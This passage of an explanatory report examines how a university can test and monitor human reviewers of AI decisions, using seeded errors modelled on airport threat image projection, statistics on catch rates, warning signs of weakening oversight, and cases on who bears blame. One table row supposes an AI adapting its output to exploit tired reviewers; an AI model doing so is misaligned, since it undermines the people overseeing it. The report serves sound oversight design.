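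Appeals are more useful as clues to other mistakes. If three students win appeals over letters from the same hospital, staff should reopen the other refusals that involved a letter from that hospital.

### Seeded errors in airport screening

A university can also plant *seeded errors*, outputs known to be wrong, among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports have an established version of this called threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into some of the X-ray images of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%, and records whether the screener responds.

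The January 2023 text of the EU rules sets out the practice in detail (EUR-Lex, 2023). Screeners get no warning before a projected threat and see a message afterwards, whether or not they spotted it. Each logs in with a unique identifier, and the system can store their results for at least 12 months. An airport that uses the projections as on-the-job training needs a library of at least 6,000 images. It must also evaluate each screener every six months and use the results to plan training. Screeners who fail to recertify in time lose permission to work as screeners.

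Other fields do something similar. American clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

The best evidence on whether such tests measure anything useful comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who caught more of the projected threats also tended to catch more of the real items, so the projections are some guide to real performance.

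But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% on the projections doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Scores also rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the pictures.

### Seeding errors in a university

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy and introducing a single known change. This method would also work for making seeds. For a resit request, two experienced members of staff could independently conclude that a closed case deserved a new sitting. Someone would then alter the AI's summary to give the date on the hospital letter as the only day of the stay, and change the draft to a refusal.

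Reviewers' scores depend heavily on which errors are planted. In the experiment with company emissions figures, participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes but only 31% of errors that required applying a rule. At those rates, reviewers would score 65% on a test with 40 spelling mistakes and 20 rule errors, but 48% on a test with 20 spelling mistakes and 40 rule errors. The planted errors should therefore resemble the AI's real mistakes. Blind second reviews can reveal what those are.

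Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, or 70%. With 60 similar cases they might have caught 38 or 46, so the university needs a range as well as a single figure. One standard formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (0.70), n is the number of seeds (60) and z is 1.96. The result is roughly 57% to 80%, so reviewers might be missing between 20 and 43 of every 100 such errors. With four times as many seeds and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to about 64% to 75%. If the university gives reviewers more time and they catch 47 of the next 60 seeds, the improvement from 70% to 78% could easily be due to chance.

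A test of this size gives very little information about individual reviewers. If six reviewers get ten seeds each, and one catches six while another catches nine, the ranges for their catch rates are 31% to 83% and 60% to 98%, which overlap. At the airport, screeners needed an average of 125 projected threats each over six months for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for the person, which required 214 threats. Few university reviewers would see that many seeds, so a small test should not decide anyone's job.

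Seeded errors also don't show how often reviewers reverse correct outputs. As Buser explains, a screener who becomes more willing to stop bags will find more threats but also stop more harmless bags, without getting better at telling the two apart. The university should therefore include cases where it knows the AI is right, because reviewers who reverse too many of those can do more harm than good.

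*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that seeded tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Ghanem proposes a ratio that could help reveal this. It divides the share of the AI's own errors that a checker misses by the share of seeded errors they miss. In the examples above, reviewers missed six of the AI's ten errors (60%) and 18 of the 60 seeds (30%), which gives a ratio of 2. That could mean the seeds were too easy or too recognisable, or that reviewers share some of the AI's blind spots. It could also be chance, since there were only ten of the AI's own errors.

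### Keeping seeded errors away from students

The main danger of seeding is that a wrong refusal reaches a real student. If the university alters the output in a live case and the reviewer approves it, only the software can still stop the refusal before the student loses the exam. Even if the reviewer catches the error, the student may wait longer for an answer.

The university should instead plant copies of closed cases in the queue, with invented names and no real student record or email address behind them. When a reviewer approves one, the software should save the answer, show the reviewer what was wrong, and send nothing. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted cases and check every day that none has changed a real record. It would also be sensible, before the first test begins, to try to make a planted case change a real record or send an email.

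The university could avoid the risk by running the test outside the live queue, but reviewers would then know it was a test and probably try harder. Seeds in the live queue also take time from real students. At twelve minutes each, 60 seeds use 12 of the 200 review hours. Staff should know that tests take place, as the airport screeners did, but not which cases are tests.

### Signs that oversight is weakening

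Seeded tests produce results at most once every few months, so the university also needs something to monitor between tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes several signs of weakening oversight but doesn't test any of them.

| Sign | What it may mean | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Review time falls while approvals hold steady, or doesn't rise for complex cases | Reviewers are reading less | Draws on earlier research into AI-assisted decisions |
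| Reviewers disagree with the AI less and less | They are giving in | Draws on earlier research into doctors' fatigue with computer alerts |
| Reviewers don't ask for more information when the stakes rise | They have stopped investigating | New proposal, untested |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | Their judgement has got worse | Airport data support planted errors as a measure |
| The AI's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | The AI may be adapting to weak review | New proposal, untested |

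Most of these signs can have innocent causes. Reviewers also disagree with the AI less often when a supplier improves it, and they work faster once they learn where to find the dates in a hospital letter. Planted errors are the most direct check, but the best evidence for them comes from people looking at X-rays rather than reading documents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found no published test of this kind on the staff at leading AI companies who review what automated monitors flag.

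A good test result also goes out of date. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the effect of using an algorithm for the first time from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it after long use. A test in the first month measures only the first effect. To estimate all three, they propose a trial in which people start and stop using the algorithm at different, randomly chosen times. A university with six reviewers can't run such a trial properly, but it can repeat its seeded test every term.

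*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also warns that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that measures can stop working once they become targets. For example, a reviewer who needs a 3% override rate can reach it by reversing a few correct outputs.

The ICO's audit toolkit has checks for the institution as well as the reviewer. The institution should set its sampling method, sample size and tolerable error rate, report the results to senior managers and keep caseloads manageable. It also needs a way to re-review decisions if there is a "rogue" reviewer.

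The ICO also suggests that institutions consider a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which they give reviewers deliberately misleading information when the reviewers disagree with the AI. A reviewer who rejects the resit refusal might then read a plausible but false argument for refusing. This would test whether reviewers stick to a correct judgement under pressure, which ordinary seeded errors do not test. The ICO gives no figures on how well any of these checks work.

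### Acting on a poor result

The university should decide what counts as a poor result before it runs the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. If it wants to be confident that reviewers catch at least 70% of wrong refusals, catching 42 out of 60 is not enough, because the true rate could be as low as 57%.

The right fix depends on why reviewers missed the errors, which the university can investigate by giving them similar closed cases under different conditions. If they catch far more errors with twelve minutes per case than with three, they need more time. Unless the university hires more staff, it will have to review fewer cases, starting with the riskiest. If reviewers find the errors when working from the documents alone but miss them after reading the AI's draft, the software should hide the draft until they have saved their own view. If they do worse late in the day,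 they need shorter sessions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that missing a planted error could trigger a break or a change of task.

Some reviewers may miss the errors even with plenty of time and no AI. They need training, or the university needs different reviewers.

After any change, the university should test again with new seeds. If the catch rate is still too low, or if staff make fewer mistakes without the AI than with it, the university should withdraw the tool and have staff decide the requests themselves. The ICO advises having a fallback ready for this, such as a return to manual processing. The university should also reopen refusals that went through the failed review, starting with students who can still sit the exam.

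## Who is answerable when an approved decision is wrong?

If the university discovers that it wrongly refused the resit student, it may say that the staff member who approved the email was responsible. This could mean that he helped to cause the refusal, that he deserves blame for it, or that he owes the student an explanation and a remedy.

The AI misread the hospital letter, the university chose to use that AI, and the reviewer clicked "approve", so all three helped to cause the refusal. But according to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people are responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the situation well enough. The reviewer therefore deserves some blame if he had the letter and ten minutes to read it, but hardly any if the screen hid it from him.

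The explanation and remedy have to come from someone who can provide them. The reviewer may have no power to arrange a new exam once the refusal has gone out, and he can't find the other students whose letters the AI misread. The university can do both, and it owes the student an explanation and a remedy even if nobody deserves blame. Otherwise, she would lose her exam because the mistake was innocent.

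### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed while flying from Brazil to France in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot could not work without them. Control passed to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor the systems more than they fly by hand. The switch to manual control also turned off the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling the plane. One of the two pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled.

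The pilots should have known to point the nose down to get out of the stall. But neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

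The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's response, their training and the feedback they got from the system. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The certification rules also favoured the machine, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.

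Elish accepts that people's actions contribute to such accidents, but argues that the blame they receive is out of proportion to their control. She studied press coverage of a few famous accidents, which can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because the technicians could not have known about the software fault and partly because investigators had spent months on the case before it became public.

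A university investigating the resit refusal will find the reviewer's name in the log within minutes, but it may take weeks to find what the AI did wrong. The university should therefore check how the AI handled similar letters before deciding whom to blame.

Blaming the wrong person can also leave the fault in place. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a collision involving the USS McCain, an American destroyer. The touchscreens showed which station had control of the steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised it was the wrong station. The US Navy found the captain at fault, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. It later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls.

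### The jobs of a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons why lawmakers might put a person in the loop. They may want someone to:

- correct the system's errors and biases, or adapt its output to an individual case
- take over or shut the system down when it fails
- give reasons for the decision
- protect the dignity of the person affected
- take responsibility for the outcome
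- show that somebody has done something about the risks
- slow the system down
- keep a job that the system would otherwise replace
- help people to use the system

The powers a reviewer needs depend on the job. To correct an error, a reviewer must be able to change the result. To explain a decision, a reviewer must understand how the system reached it, but need not be able to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to take the blame, needs no power. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

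One person often does several of these jobs, but they can conflict. Suppose the resit reviewer also has to phone students and justify refusals. The more refusals he has defended, the harder he may find it to admit that the next one is wrong. If he also takes the blame for any override that turns out badly, he has a reason to leave errors uncorrected. A university could instead have him check the evidence, have an adviser talk to the students, and make a senior manager answer for the system.

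Institutions may also disguise one role as another. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs can easily claim that they are needed to correct errors. Protecting those jobs may be a good aim, but the institution should state that aim openly, because improving the AI might correct more errors than keeping the professionals.

### Who gets the blame in experiments

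Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people blame a person more for a team's mistake when the other team member is an AI than when it is another human. Across four experiments, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. They were not told which member had made the mistake.

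On a 100-point scale, participants gave the person between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI rather than a human, even when they imagined being that person. In the fourth experiment, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 with an AI teammate and 45.3 with a human one. The researchers suggest that people see an AI as having little freedom of choice, so they assume the human could have questioned or overridden it. That assumption is wrong for a reviewer who sees only a summary and an "approve" button. The participants were imagining the situation, though, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

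The effect may be weaker when the AI only gives advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants saw people who followed an AI's advice as slightly more responsible than people who followed a human's, but did not punish them more.

Medical experiments suggest that disagreeing with an AI is risky for the reviewer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Americans acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a medical AI company, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed if an AI had found it, compared with 50.0% if the AI had missed it too. When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the 72.9% fell to 48.8%. A university that wants to judge its reviewers fairly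 should therefore consider the AI's error rate as well as the case that went wrong.

Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that, in a later study by the same team, 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, while 53% faulted one who read it twice. Both radiologists missed the bleed, so the jurors seem to have credited visible effort. A second reading may also help reviewers find mistakes, but this result doesn't show that.

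In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where a cancer patient came to harm. The patient was harmed in every version of the case, but the versions differed in whether the AI had recommended a standard or a non-standard dose and whether the doctor followed its advice.

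The 1,202 American participants gave the doctor 4.74 for overriding the AI to give the non-standard dose, but 5.16 for giving it on the AI's recommendation. The treatment and the harm were the same, so the AI's support made the decision look more reasonable. A group of 248 German physicians showed the same pattern, but German laypeople did not clearly show it. Following the AI's advice did not clearly count against the doctor in any group. If people judge lecturers the same way, a lecturer who is unsure about an AI's mark will be safer approving it.

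Faas and colleagues studied how responsible reviewers feel. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but the AI let each person select from six, four, two or only one of them. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two, four or six did not differ from one another.

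The people with only one available action had also made the best decisions in the earlier rounds, because the AI always left them the right one. Restricting a reviewer's choices can therefore reduce both errors and the reviewer's sense of responsibility. A reviewer who can only approve still risks being blamed by others as if they had had a choice.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Crootof and colleagues describe how MiDAS flagged people and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody checked. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement.

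A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong, as were 44% of those that staff reviewed. Even with a human reviewer, there were about four false accusations for every five correct ones. The two groups of cases may have been different, so these figures don't show that human review halved the errors. According to State of Michigan (2017), the agency has required trained staff to review every potential fraud case since August 2015, but the 44% error rate suggests that review alone may not be enough.

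The people the state had wrongly accused paid first, losing wages and tax refunds. The agency later issued $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades, and the governor replaced its leadership. Claimants had sued in 2015, but the state disputed that it owed them compensation until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022). The state then agreed to pay $20 million, although not everyone it had wrongly accused was eligible. A judge gave the settlement final approval 15 months later, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

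So the state, and ultimately its taxpayers, paid about $41 million on top of the cost of the system. Nobody had to prove that a particular employee was to blame. But the claimants waited years because the state disputed what it owed them, and a student with an exam in three weeks can't wait for a university and its software supplier to settle a similar dispute.

### Dividing the duties in a university

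*Who, Me?*, an opinion piece in The EDU Ledger (2026), argues that AI lets institutions pass blame along a workflow even when people remain in the loop. The EDPS likewise warns that adding a person should not be a way to "deflect accountability" for a system's decisions. A university can avoid this by working out beforehand what each party controls and giving it matching duties:

| Who | What they control | What they should do |
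|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Whether to read the essay, what mark to give, whether to report a fault | Form an honest judgement, give reasons, and say when there is too little time |
| Department | Who reviews, how many essays they get and how long they have | Provide enough time, act on reported faults, and protect staff who override the AI |
| University | Which AI to buy, how to test it, how appeals work, when to withdraw it | Explain the decision, correct it, and look for other affected students |
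| Supplier | The model, its updates and much of what the software records | Disclose known weaknesses and changes, supply records, and fix faults |

The person closest to the AI's output may have little control over it. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* gave feedback every week, but the lecturer decided whether it would change the AI, and the researchers used it for an update only once. If a tutor had reported a wrong explanation and the AI had then repeated it to another student, blaming the tutor would have been unfair.

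Suppose a lecturer has ten hours to review an AI's marks for 120 essays, or five minutes each. After an update, the AI ignores footnotes and marks essays down as if they had no sources. The lecturer approves a 52 for an essay that deserves a 64. The supplier, the university, the department and the lecturer all helped cause the mistake.

Blame depends on what each party knew and could have done. If the supplier knew about the fault and kept quiet, it deserves much of the blame. If it warned the university but nobody told the lecturers, the university does. If the lecturer saw the footnotes, realised that the AI had missed them and still approved the mark of 52, the lecturer does too. If five minutes was too short to read the essay, the department shares the blame because it set that limit, but the lecturer should have said so instead of approving the mark.

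None of this affects what the university owes the student. She has no contract with the supplier and no control over the lecturer's workload, so the university should have the essay re-marked and then recover any costs from the supplier. It should also recheck every other essay with footnotes. The university might not be able to defend the mark as academic judgement, and it may struggle to explain the mark without the supplier's records. A university should secure access to those records before it signs the contract.

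### Would reviewers become careless?

If the university always corrects mistakes, reviewers might take less care. A lecturer who has nothing to lose from a wrong mark may prefer to spend the evening on research. This worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence about it. The drone experiment suggests that people still feel responsible if they have a real choice, but it did not test what happens when an institution accepts the consequences. People who feel responsible may also still be careless.

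The usual alternative, blaming the reviewer for whatever goes wrong, has its own problems. The mock-juror studies suggest that reviewers can often protect themselves by agreeing with the AI, as the Polish job centre counsellors could. Lecturers who expect punishment for every mistake may also hide the ones they discover. A university that can blame a lecturer for a wrong mark also has less reason to pay for the extra hours that might have prevented the error.

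The lecturer can still be answerable when the university has the duty to provide a remedy. Employers often compensate people for their staff's mistakes and can still discipline staff who were negligent. A university could hold lecturers to account for things they control, such as whether they read the essay, recorded their own view and reported suspected faults. It should not punish a lecturer who reviewed an essay properly but missed an error that was hard to spot. A lecturer who has ten hours to review the 120 marks but approves them all in twenty minutes should answer to the department, but the student should not have to wait for the outcome to have her essay re-marked.
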